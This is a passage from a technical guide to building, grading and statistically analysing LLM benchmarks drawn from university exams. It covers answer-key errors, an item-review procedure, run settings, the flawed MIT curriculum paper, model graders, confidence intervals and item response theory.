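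Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions. They approved 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Some revisions fixed notation or written solutions, so the 46% of questions revised is not the rate of wrong answer keys. One corrected question was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. It asked how often the second model accepts a draft when the two models are the same. The original key gave a rate below 1 because of small numerical differences between computations on the hardware, while the corrected key gives the theoretical rate of exactly 1. The question could have avoided the dispute by specifying whether it meant the rate in theory or on actual hardware.

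After the revisions, seven models scored between 7.8 and 11.5 points higher, and their order stayed the same except that a tie for fourth place disappeared. The errors had therefore distorted the scores much more than the ranking. The size of the rise calls for some caution because Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested, and because they used models' answers to help find faulty items. Human experts made the final decisions, but a search based on models' answers mostly finds corrections that raise scores.

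### Repairs that add new faults

MMLU-Pro was partly an attempt to fix MMLU, and its extra distractors lowered scores as intended. But *BenchMarker* found that the share of questions with implausible distractors rose from 7% in MMLU to 17% in MMLU-Pro, and the share with more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22%. For example, one question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The answer marked correct is "zero", but the added distractor "does not change" is also correct, so even a model that understands the physics has to guess between them.

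If 22% of the items had two equally good options, a perfect solver that chose between them at random would score only 89%. The judges make mistakes, so this is a rough figure, but it shows how a repair can make a test harder without making it a better test of reasoning. Gema and colleagues add that some of MMLU's errors remain in MMLU-Pro.

Filtering can have similar side effects. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the most plausible continuation of a short text. The cleaning reduced the share of items with several right answers from 18% to 4%, but the share with grammatical mismatches between question and options rose from 68% to 79%. The model that Chandak and colleagues trained on options alone also scored higher on GoldenSwag (93%) than on HellaSwag (87%).

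Asking a model to rewrite flawed items is not yet reliable. *BenchMarker* tested this by giving three models, including GPT-5.2, a set of TruthfulQA items with a list of the errors in each. The share of items with two or more errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten items had a new error.

### A review procedure for an item bank

The following procedure combines these checks. The numbers are for the invented statistics course, assuming that all 200 of its items have four options.

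1. Have someone who knows the subject solve every item before seeing the key, with the options covered where the question allows it. They then ask the questions Gema and colleagues put to their experts, in order. Is the question clear and complete? Are the options clear? Is exactly one of them right? Is it the one in the key?
2. Look for options that stand out by length, grammar or subject, and for distractors nobody would choose. A model judge can draw up a first list, but a person should decide. Second right answers and missing information matter most, and unsorted numbers can wait.
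3. Give three strong models the options alone, in shuffled order, and ask each for an answer and a guess at the question. If all three guessed blindly and independently, they would all be right on about 3 of the 200 items (200 × 1/64), so a much longer list suggests cues or memory. Rewrite the options if the guessed question is wrong. If it is right, search for the item online before crediting the models with working it out.
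4. Run the models on the full items. A second expert solves every item on which most models agree on an option other than the key, plus a random sample of 30 items on which the models match the key. Without that sample, the review would miss wrong keys that the models share or have memorised.
5. Change as little as possible in a faulty item. Zhai and colleagues had two teams propose repairs separately and a third group choose between them, which a small project can imitate with three people. Repeat the earlier steps on every changed item. If the experts still can't agree, move the item to a separate uncertain set and leave it out of the main score.
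6. Publish the number of items kept, revised, removed and left uncertain, with a version number and the models' scores before and after the review.

Removing flawed questions leaves gaps in the test blueprint, so someone has to write replacements for the same cells. The replacements need the same review, since they have had less scrutiny than any other questions in the bank.

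## Running the model and grading its answers

Even when the questions have been reviewed, the same model can get very different scores depending on how the evaluator runs it and marks its replies. For example, GPT-4 scored both 55.9% and 85.1% on the same questions at EPFL.

### Settings to fix and publish

The evaluator should fix these settings before the run and publish them in enough detail for someone else to repeat it.

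| Setting | What to publish | How it can change the score |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact identifier, date of the run, any compression | Developers update models without changing the product's name |
| Prompt | The full text, including instructions on format | Asking for reasoning first often helps |
| Examples | Every worked example and the rule for choosing it | An example too close to the question gives away the answer |
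| Tools | Web search, code, calculator, course notes | A search can find a published solution |
| Reasoning budget | The limit on what the model may write before answering | A low limit cuts off long solutions |
| Temperature | The number that controls how much replies vary between runs | It affects how much a second attempt can add |
| Attempts | How many per item, and how they combine into one mark | Taking the best of several can only raise the score |
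| Missing answers | The rule for cut-off replies, refusals and technical errors | Leaving them out usually raises the score |

In *SciEx*, Dinh, Mullov and colleagues (2024) ran the open model Qwen-72B with its weights compressed to 2 bits each, far below their original precision. Its exam score of 35.4% is therefore for the compressed version, and the full model might have done better.

*Classroom Final Exam* (CFE-Bench) asked every model to reason step by step and used the temperature each model's developer recommended, or 0.7 if there was no recommendation. It limited reasoning models to 16,000 tokens of thinking (a token is a word or part of a word) but set no limit on the final answer. A model that needs 30,000 tokens for a long derivation could score higher with a larger limit.

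A sensible rule for replies that hit such a limit is to count them as wrong, publish how many there were, and rerun them with a higher token limit for a separate score. Suppose a model gets 150 of the statistics course's 200 items right and runs out of tokens on another 12. Counting those 12 as wrong gives 75%. Leaving them out gives 150/188, or about 80%, which is too high because long replies tend to come from hard questions.

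An evaluator can fairly repeat a call that failed because of a server error. But refusals and endless repetition, which Dinh and colleagues saw occasionally, come from the model itself and should count toward its score.

### One answer, a vote or the best of several

Suppose a model answers each of two items five times. Each try is independent, with a 60% chance of being right on the first item and a 30% chance on the second.

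| Rule | First item | Second item | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Right at least three times in five | 68% | 16% | 42% |
| Right at least once in five | 99% | 83% | 91% |

The last row comes from 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, where *p* is the chance of success on one try.

The one-answer score measures how often a user who asks once gets the right answer. Running every item five times and averaging the marks estimates the same thing with less random variation. A majority vote keeps the most common of five answers, which a user can do without knowing the right one. Voting helps on items the model usually gets right and hurts on items where it keeps making the same mistake. If its wrong answers differ from each other, the right one can win with only two votes, so the 16% is a lower limit.

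Best-of-several scoring, which produced the 85.1% at EPFL, is fair only if users can recognise the right answer themselves. They sometimes can, for instance by running a program on tests that came with the assignment. If the evaluator instead picks the best answer by looking at the key, the score describes something no user could do.

Scores for individual EPFL courses show the same pattern. In tests by Borges and colleagues on 72 open questions from one computer science course, GPT-4 scored 54.2% on the plain questions, 53.8% with a vote over eight prompts and 79.3% with the best of the eight. On 223 questions from another course, the vote raised the score from 68.5% to 73.1%, and the best of the eight scored 89.4%.

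### The MIT curriculum paper

*Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models*, a 2023 MIT paper by Zhang, Florin and colleagues, shows how far loose attempt rules and an unchecked grader can inflate a score. The team collected 4,550 questions from 30 courses in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. They tested GPT-4 on 288 of the image-free questions and also used it to grade the answers.

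| Method, each added to the ones before | Reported score |
|---|---|
| Plain question | 90% |
| Similar questions with solutions as examples | 93% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 95% |
| Criticising its own answer | 97% |
| Prompts that cast it as an expert | 100% |

News of the perfect score spread quickly online. Three final-year MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, looked into it and concluded within two hours that the dataset was suspect.

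The technology site Wccftech (2023) reports that the students found ten questions that could not be solved from the information given. A Chinese-language account, Proginn's *GPT-4拿MIT满分遭质疑!爆火论文数据集漏洞百出,马库斯、LeCun震惊*, describes one that asks for a comparison of two disks and is described as a variation on Problem 2, but doesn't include that problem. With ten such questions among the 288, a perfect solver would get at most 278, or 96.5%, so the reported 100% was evidence of a fault in the run or the grading. Other benchmark builders can make the same check by looking at the marks for any items they later find to be unsolvable.

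The worked examples also leaked answers. For each test question, the program searched the dataset for the most similar questions and put them into the prompt with their solutions. This is a normal technique if the examples differ enough. But the students found 14 duplicates or near-duplicates among the 288, according to Proginn, and some examples matched the test question word for word, so GPT-4 only had to copy the solution. An evaluator can prevent this by taking examples from outside the test and removing near-copies before the run.

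The third fault was in the retries. Wccftech reports that the program used the recorded correct answer to decide when to move on to another method, and AIM's *The Rise of Lame LLM Papers* describes the program as prompting GPT-4 again until it answered correctly. A question counted as solved once any method had succeeded, so adding methods could raise the score but not lower it. The increase from 90% to 100% is therefore no evidence that self-criticism or expert prompts help, since asking again would have solved some of the questions anyway.

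Chowdhuri and fellow students then ran GPT-4 on the plain questions, with no examples, and regraded the answers by hand. They judged about 58% of the first 96 answers correct and 32% incorrect. The rest were invalid or mostly correct. Even if all of those earned full marks, the score would be about 68%, far below the reported 90%.

This regrade was provisional, because outside volunteers with PhD-level expertise did some of the marking and the students had not finished checking it. AIM gives an earlier figure of 62.5%. The most likely cause of the gap is that GPT-4 marked its own answers too generously, although the students also found coding errors that garbled some of the original prompts. Leaked examples can't explain the gap, because the plain questions included no examples.

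Iddo Drori, who had posted the paper, withdrew it after nine days. Three co-authors at MIT said in a statement that he had posted it without the consent of many of his co-authors. One of the three, Armando Solar-Lezama, also said that instructors had not permitted the use of their course materials, according to iSchools' *News Feature* (2023).

### Checking the answer instead of the whole solution

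CFE-Bench provides a direct comparison of grading methods. Its 449 problems come from university homework and exams, and each has one or more answer variables with a name, a type, a description and a correct value. In one problem, a heavy block of mass *M* slides towards a stationary puck of much smaller mass *m*, which is a distance *L* from a wall. All collisions are elastic, and the solver has to find how close the block gets to the wall. The annotation reads roughly like this:

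> Variable: x
> Type: formula
> Description: the minimum distance between the block and the wall
> Value: L√(m/M)

Suppose a model writes two pages about the collisions and concludes that the block stops at L/√(M/m). A model grader first extracts this formula from the reply, using the question and the variable's description but not the correct value. It then compares the formula with the key and finds them equal.

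Now suppose a reply gets the collisions right but gives L × m/M as its final answer. If the block is 100 times heavier than the puck, this formula gives L/100, but the correct distance is L/10. A grader comparing the whole reply with the instructor's whole solution may accept it because much of the physics matches. The variable check compares only the two final formulas, so it is much more likely to reject the reply.

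To test three grading methods, experts marked Gemini 3 Flash's solutions to the 305 text-only problems, and a small GPT model then graded the same solutions with each method. The error counts are averages.

| What the grader compares | Agreement with experts | Wrong solutions accepted | Right solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reply with whole reference solution | 89.7% | 20.5 | 11 |
| Whole reply with the correct values | 96.7% | 8.5 | 1.5 |
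| Extracted values with the correct values | 98.0% | 1.25 | 4.75 |

Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the total. The first method would raise the score by about 3 points (9.5 extra solutions out of 305) and the third would lower it by about 1. The difference matters more for retries. Roughly 125 of the 305 solutions were wrong, so the first method accepted about one wrong solution in six. If its mistakes were independent, a model with five tries at a question it can't solve would get a pass with probability

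1 − (5/6)⁵ ≈ 0.60

Extraction can also introduce grading errors. The instructions tell the grader to strip units from numerical answers, so a reply of 100 cm could become "100" and be marked wrong when the key is 1 m, unless the description fixes the unit. The method also needs careful preparation. Seventeen experts spent 945 hours on the benchmark, about two hours for every problem they kept, although much of that time went to screening and revising the problems. The test of the graders used only one model's solutions, so the error rates could differ for models that write in another style.

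These were the scores in February 2026 for five of the strongest models, counting a problem as right only if every variable was right.

| Model | Text only | With images | All 449 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.9% | 48.6% | 59.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.7% | 48.6% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.1% | 43.8% | 48.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.8% | 36.8% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 48.5% | 45.1% | 47.4% |

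The table records results from early 2026. Developers have since released stronger models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so it does not show what AI can do now.

### Model graders beside lecturers

Proofs and explanations can't be reduced to a few variables, so a person or a model has to read them. For SciEx, Dinh and colleagues collected 154 questions from ten computer science exams at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and had seven models answer them. Lecturers, mostly those who had written the questions, marked the 1,120 answers as they would students' work. Claude 3 Opus scored highest with 59.4%, compared with a student average of 45.3%.

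The lecturers didn't know which model had written an answer, but they knew that a student hadn't written it. Students write by hand and have limited time, while the models produced long typed answers. This could have biased the marks in either direction. *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (2025) avoided the problem in an algorithms course by submitting GPT answers anonymously to the exam graders, who didn't know about the experiment.

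Three models then marked the SciEx answers. GPT-4V's marks matched the lecturers' best, with a correlation of 0.948 on whole exams. On single questions, the best correlations were only a little above 0.7. Adding up the marks for a whole exam cancels many of the errors on individual questions, and it isn't hard to tell a model that earns 59% from one that earns 22%. The whole-exam correlation therefore supports using GPT-4V to rank models of very different ability, but not to decide whether a particular answer is right.

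A model's marks can also correlate highly with human marks and still be wrong. GPT-4V gave Qwen 42.0%, while the lecturers gave it 35.4%, and the difference was enough to swap Qwen's and Mixtral's places in the ranking. Averages can also hide large errors in individual courses. At EPFL, GPT-4's marks differed from human marks by 2.75 points on average, but by as much as 26 points in one course.

The SciEx graders failed in recognisable ways:

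- **Too many full marks.** Without a reference answer or examples, Mixtral gave full marks to 67.6% of answers. The lecturers agreed with only 18% of those full marks.
- **Copied marks.** When the prompt included one marked answer to the same question but no reference answer, Mixtral and GPT-4V repeated its mark 25% of the time.
- **Trouble with stronger models.** Without reference answers, GPT-4V always ranked itself above Claude, whereas the lecturers had Claude slightly ahead. The gap was only 1.2 points, so this is weak evidence of self-preference.

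Reference answers generally improved grading. When GPT-4V graded text questions without examples, reference answers raised the correlation between its grades and the lecturers' from 0.61 to 0.70. On image questions, they lowered it from 0.68 to 0.54, but there were only 33 such questions.

### How one sentence can break a grader

*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, from September 2026, tested newer LLM graders than those in SciEx, using a computer vision exam with 570 students and a machine learning exam with 1,038. Two people had marked every submission independently, so the study could compare the models' errors with the disagreement between human markers.

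On the vision exam, the two human graders' totals differed by an average of 2.61 marks out of 35. Gemini 3 Flash was off by 1.64, but this comparison makes the model look better than it should, because the study measured its error against the average of the two graders. If they gave 24 and 28, a third grader who also gave 24 would be 2 marks from the average, even though the first two were 4 apart.

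A fairer test compares how much the model typically disagrees with each of two human graders to how much those two disagree with each other. By this measure, Gemini 3 Flash still did better than a human grader, GPT-5.5 did about as well, and Claude Opus 5 did worse. Graders can agree and still be wrong, though, and some human pairs disagreed four times as much as others.

The researchers then told the model graders to be harsh, with instructions that included "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." On the vision exam, the marks from 14 of 17 open models (ones that anyone can download and run) then differed from the human average by at least 8 out of 35. Three gave nearly everyone zero. The instructions to withhold credit caused the problem, not the word "harsh", and larger models were not consistently less affected. The leading commercial models became stricter but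 still graded the answers.

In two of the runs, the researchers read the grader's explanations for scores of 0. In 20% of these cases in one run and 43% in the other, the grader had listed work that deserved partial credit. An evaluator can look for such contradictions by reading a sample of explanations alongside the scores.

On the machine learning exam, the same harsh instructions improved grading by seven of the 17 models, because they partly offset those models' earlier generosity. A prompt that works on one exam may therefore fail on another. After training on about 3,900 human-marked answers from both exams, small open models graded at human level or better, and the harsh instructions barely affected them. Such training is realistic for a university that already has double-marked scripts, but less so for someone building a new test.

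Both exams came from one university, and the graders read students' code without running it. Model answers also differ from student answers. The lecturers in SciEx noticed that some model answers were well written but poor in content, while well-written student answers usually have good content too. A benchmark builder should therefore check the grader on answers from the models being tested. About 100 answers would do for a first check, with two people marking each one without knowing which model wrote it. The builder should count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately for each model, because a grader that wrongly accepts more answers from only one model can change the ranking.

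### Partial credit and marks for working

CFE-Bench reports a second score that gives partial credit. If a problem has three variables and the model gets two right, the problem counts as 67% on this score and zero on the stricter one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall result was 66.0% with partial credit and 59.7% without. Partial credit is closer to how a course would mark a problem with separate parts.

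Neither score includes marks for the working. The block-and-puck question requires an explicit analysis of each collision, but the variable check doesn't test whether the model gave one. An examiner might give the question four marks, three for the analysis and one for the formula.

| Reply | Final answer only | Analysis and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound analysis, right formula | 4 | 4 |
| Sound analysis, slip in the last line | 0 | 3 |
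| Right formula, no valid analysis | 4 | 1 |

The second column doesn't distinguish the first reply from the third, so the third column is better evidence for a claim about reasoning. The rubric should accept any valid method and specify how to mark later steps that use an earlier wrong answer. If a model gets the wrong mean in part (a) of a statistics question and uses it correctly in part (b), many examiners would give the marks for (b), but a grading script that compares both numbers with the key would give none.

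Marking the working means reading the whole solution again, and CFE-Bench's grader made most of its mistakes doing this. Splitting the rubric into separate yes-or-no questions seems likely to help, but there is little evidence that it does. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* removed the itemised breakdown from a cheap Gemini model's prompt, and the model's average error barely changed. Removing the reference solution added about 0.8 marks and made the slightly strict grader generous.

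A practical arrangement is to check the final answer by its variables, grade the working by a rubric with the reference solution in the grader's prompt, and publish the two scores separately. A person can then read the replies that pass one check and fail the other. Those with a right answer but failed working need the most attention, since the model may have guessed, memorized the result or used a valid method that the rubric doesn't cover.

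## Calculating how precise a score is

Even with perfect marking, a score depends partly on which questions are in the test. A different set from the same syllabus might have given the model a slightly higher or lower score. The standard error estimates the typical size of this variation. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a four-point gap between two models could be due to the choice of questions alone. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks in their review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

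### From one item to a 95% interval

Suppose a model would get a share *p* of all possible items on the syllabus right. Each item in the test then earns 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. The variance of that mark, meaning its average squared distance from *p*, is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

The variances of independent items add up, so the total of *n* marks has variance *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing the total by *n* to get the score divides the variance by *n*², and the standard error (SE) is the square root of the result:

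SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The evaluator doesn't know *p*, so they use the observed score in its place. With many items, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of *p* in about 95% of draws, so the 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 × SE.

A model that gets 17 out of 25 questions right scores 68%, with a standard error of √(0.68 × 0.32 / 25), or about 9.3 points. The 95% confidence interval is plus or minus 18 points, from 50% to 86%, a range that runs from a bare pass to a very good mark. For a score of 150 out of 200, or 75%, the interval is plus or minus 6 points. Halving the error takes four times as many questions, so measuring a score of 75% to within 3 points takes about 800.

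The formula breaks down on small tests. A model with 25 out of 25 would have a standard error of zero, as if its ability were known exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true scores and found that the usual 95% intervals contained the truth only 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for *z* = 1.96 is

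(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The 95% Wilson interval is 87% to 100% for the perfect score out of 25 and 48% to 83% for 17 out of 25. Standard statistics software calculates it, so there is little reason to use a cruder method for a section with ten items.

These intervals estimate how a model would perform on items outside the test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the test items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls performance on that population "generalized accuracy" and performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy". Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without a clear difference in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is the right measure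 for a claim about a course, but the interval applies only to items like those in the bank, not to other courses.

### The error of a stratified score

For a weighted score, each section contributes its own variance multiplied by the square of its weight:

SE = √(*w*₁²*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + … + *w*ₖ²*p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ)/*n*ₖ)

Take the five-section physics course, with weights of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10% and section scores of 95, 90, 70, 60 and 40%. If the builder allocates 100 items in proportion to the weights, the standard error in percentage points is

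√(1.43 + 2.25 + 4.20 + 3.60 + 2.40) ≈ 3.7

A simple random sample of 100 items with the same 78% score has a standard error of √(78 × 22 / 100), or about 4.1 percentage points. Stratifying removes the risk of drawing too many mechanics items by chance, and a simple random sample would need about 24 more items to match the stratified sample's precision.

A bank whose items are not allocated in proportion to the syllabus weights gives a less precise score than a proportional bank of the same size. The full physics bank has 400 items but only 10 on modern physics, and its syllabus-weighted score has a standard error of 2.5 points. About 220 items allocated in proportion would give the same standard error. Modern physics alone contributes 39% of the score's variance, so adding ten items on that topic would reduce the standard error to 2.2 points, whereas adding ten mechanics items would hardly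 change it.

### Comparing two models on the same items

On the 449 problems of *Classroom Final Exam*, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 268 right and Gemini 3 Flash got 249, a gap of 4.2 percentage points. Each score has a standard error of about 2.3 points. If the two models had taken different tests, the standard error of the gap would be √(2.3² + 2.3²), or about 3.3 points, and dividing the gap by its standard error would give *z* ≈ 1.3. That is well below the usual threshold of 1.96, which two equally good models would exceed in either direction only 5% of the time.

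But the models answered the same problems, so only the ones on which they disagreed affect the gap. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be a coin toss, worth +1 or −1, and the total over *d* tosses would have a standard error of √*d*. So

*z* = (problems only A got right − problems only B got right) / √*d*

The published results table gives only the totals, so the number of disagreements here is hypothetical.

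| Disagreements | Split | *z* |
|---|---|---|
| 61 | 40 to 21 | 2.4 |
| 101 | 60 to 41 | 1.9 |
| 219 | 119 to 100 | 1.3 |

Two unrelated models with these scores would disagree about as often as in the last row, which is why that row matches the unpaired result. Related models usually agree more often. The totals alone allow from 19 to 381 disagreements, which correspond to *z* values from 4.4 down to 1.0.

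Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that, across many tests and pairs of models, the paired error of the gap between two scores was close to the standard error of a single model's score. The single-model error can therefore serve as a rough estimate when only totals are available. Here, dividing the gap of 4.2 by the standard error of 2.3 gives about 1.8. This suggests a real lead, but the evidence is too weak to justify paying much extra for the higher-scoring model.

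Publishing the mark for every item would let readers calculate a score's precision instead of guessing it, drop faulty items and look for clusters. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for making this the norm and presents OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items. A builder who has to keep the questions secret can still publish a table of item numbers, sections and marks.

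Miller suggests reporting each difference between two models' scores with its paired standard error, its confidence interval and the correlation between the two sets of scores. In a made-up example, model A scores lower than model B on two of three tests, but by margins small enough to be chance. Counting wins would wrongly favor model B, because the only clear difference is model A's 2.5-point lead on the third test, which has 5,000 mathematics questions.

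Readers also need to know how many comparisons the evaluator made. Ten models form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would pass the 1.96 threshold by chance. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, corrects for this across every pair, including any the evaluator doesn't report.

### Linked sub-questions

The formulas so far assume that items are independent. Parts of one exam question often aren't, because a model that misreads the circuit in part (a) will probably lose (b) and (c) as well. Such a group is a cluster. If each question has *m* parts and the marks of two parts of the same question have correlation *r*, the standard error grows by a factor of

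√(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Suppose the 200 items of the statistics test were 50 questions with four parts each, and the model scored 75%. The simple formula gives a standard error of 3.1 points. With *r* = 0.3, the standard error is 4.2 points. If the model always got all four parts of a question right or all four wrong, it would be 6.1 points, the same as for 50 independent items.

In practice, the evaluator doesn't have to guess *r*. Miller's clustered standard error takes it from the marks themselves:

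SE² = simple SE² + (1/*n*²) × sum of (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

Here *s̄* is the overall score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different items within a cluster. When scores on the parts of a question rise and fall together, the products are mostly positive. If all questions have the same number of parts, it is simpler to average the marks within each question and treat those averages as the data, and the answer is nearly the same.

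Correcting for clusters can make the standard error much larger. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error 3.05 times the simple one. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10, so a shared passage doesn't always matter much. Exam builders should expect clusters wherever items share a figure, a data set or a template, and publish the number of clusters as well as the number of items.

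With few clusters, even the corrected interval tends to be too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues got the right coverage only with a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own difficulty. Someone with 15 long questions should use a method like that, or at least not rely on the second digit of the score.

### Why more runs can't replace more items

A model can answer the same item differently each time, so a score contains two kinds of chance: which items the builder drew, and which answers the model happened to give. With *n* items and *K* runs of each,

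variance of the score = (variance between items + average variance within an item / *K*) / *n*

Running the model more times on each item reduces only the within-item variance. In Miller's worked example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items, so the between-item variance is 1/12 and the within-item variance is 1/6. The table shows the resulting standard errors in points.

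| Runs per item | 100 items | 400 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | 2.9 | 1.4 |

A score based on 400 answers has a standard error of 2.5 points if the answers come from 400 different items, but 3.5 points if they come from running 100 items four times each. No matter how many times the 100 items are run, the score will be no more precise than one from a single run on 300 items.

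Treating repeated runs as extra items makes the error look too small. Ten runs of 100 items make 1,000 answers, for which the simple formula would give an error of 1.6 points, half the true one. The evaluator should average the runs for each item first, then calculate the error from the 100 averages. It is even worse to report only the spread of total scores between runs, as some evaluators do. Wang gives the example of two models that each repeat their own answers in every run and get 50 and 52 out of 100 right. Another 100 questions could easily reverse their order, even though their scores never vary between runs.

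Lowering the temperature to make answers repeatable doesn't make a score more precise either. If the model in Miller's example always gave its more likely answer to a true/false question, the within-item variance would fall to zero, but the variance between items would triple, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total would be the same as with one run at the original temperature, and more runs would not reduce it.

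Repeating a test improves precision more when comparing models than when scoring one model. Comparing the models' results on each question removes much of the variation caused by question difficulty, but leaves the variation between runs on the same question, which averaging reduces. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that with one run per model and this paired comparison, typical pairs of models must differ by 8 points to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. Averaging many runs lowers that to between 2 and 4 points.

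The balance also differs between tests. NIST compared two sets of reasoning questions on which models averaged about 83%. On questions about small tables of data, the models were fairly consistent from run to run but did much better on some questions than others. On questions about logical validity, their results varied more between runs and less between questions. Extra runs would therefore improve precision more for the logic set, while extra questions would help more for the table set.

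Some errors, such as those from a lenient model grader or an awkward prompt, affect the whole test at once, so adding items or runs doesn't reduce them. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that standard errors that ignored the choice of grader and prompt were 53% to 70% too small in two applications, on safety and political ideology. Adding data makes confidence intervals based on these standard errors narrower but no more accurate, so they miss the true value more often. Evaluators can correct for this by varying the grader and prompt in a small pilot and including the resulting spread in the standard error. Short answers with a numerical key need this correction much less than essays do.

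### How many items a comparison needs

The disagreement rate also tells a builder how long the test has to be. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap *g* between two models, at the usual 5% threshold and with one run each, the test needs about

*n* = 7.85 × *d* / *g*²

items, where *d* is now the share of items on which the models disagree. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², and the 0.84 comes from the 80%. With disagreement on 20% of items:

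| True gap | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 157 |
| 5 points | 628 |
| 3 points | 1,744 |
| 1 point | 15,698 |

The 200-item statistics test would reliably detect gaps of about 9 points between models, which is enough to tell a strong model from a weak one but not to rank the leading models.

In an example, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 items, and concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. The calculation mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9. The stated correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores gives 1/12, which reduces the requirement to 727 items. Both figures assume no run-to-run noise. With the noise from Miller's earlier example and a single run per model, the requirement is about 3,600. A thousand items is a reasonable target for a general benchmark, but it doesn't guarantee that a 3-point gap will be detected.

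Few courses have a thousand good questions. A benchmark builder with 200 questions can average several runs, compare models in pairs and describe models with close scores as tied.

### Item response theory

Everything above counts each item equally within its section. Item response theory instead estimates what each item reveals about a model. The formula used earlier for spreading difficulty had one value per item, its difficulty *b*. The two-parameter version adds discrimination, *a*:

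P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

θ is the model's ability, on a scale where zero is usually the ability of the average model. An item's discrimination, *a*, sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. If *a* = 2, two models with abilities of −0.5 and 0.5 have chances of 27% and 73% on an item of difficulty 0. If *a* = 0.5, their chances are 44% and 56%, so the item barely separates them.

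The information an item provides about a model is *a*²P(1 − P), and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1/√(total information). When an item's difficulty matches the model's ability, it provides 1 unit of information if *a* = 2 and 1/16 of a unit if *a* = 0.5. Reaching a standard error of 0.3 therefore takes 12 such items with *a* = 2 or 178 with *a* = 0.5.

This makes short adaptive tests possible. The program starts with an item of medium difficulty. After each answer, it updates its estimate of θ and picks the most informative item left, stopping when the standard error is small enough. Models that answer different items still get ability estimates on the same scale, but their raw percentages no longer mean much, because weak and strong models alike get about half the items right on a well-matched test. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) also warns against reading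 the pass rate on selected items as a score on the full test.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted the two-parameter formula to the results of 102 models and used it to follow six others through their training. They checked how well a model's rank on one test predicted its rank on another test of the same ability. With 10 items, the predicted rank was off by an average of 10.1 places when the items were chosen adaptively and 20.0 when they were chosen at random. With 500 items, the errors were 8.3 and 9.1, so adaptive testing helps most when the test is very short. Adaptive sets of 100 MMLU questions also contained fewer mislabelled questions, with an average of 0.01 compared with 0.75 in random sets.

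The benefit of selecting informative items depends on the item bank. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) found a large advantage when a few items carried most of the information and little advantage when the information was spread evenly. Random subsets are a reasonable alternative, although *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) notes that their accuracy varies from draw to draw.

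These calculations rest on assumptions that testing theorists developed for students, and models fit several of them poorly. The first is that one ability explains the marks. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that, under the two-parameter formula, a model with higher ability must be more likely to answer each item correctly. A model that is excellent at mechanics but poor at modern physics breaks that rule when compared with one that does about equally well in both. An adaptive test could also skip modern physics, so a builder who uses one should set a quota for each section.

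The formula also requires that, once ability is accounted for, success on one item doesn't change the probability of success on another. Linked sub-questions violate this requirement, even if a model answers each one in a fresh conversation, because, as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains, the problem isn't memory between items. If two items are about the same circuit, whatever confuses the model about that circuit can affect its answers to both.

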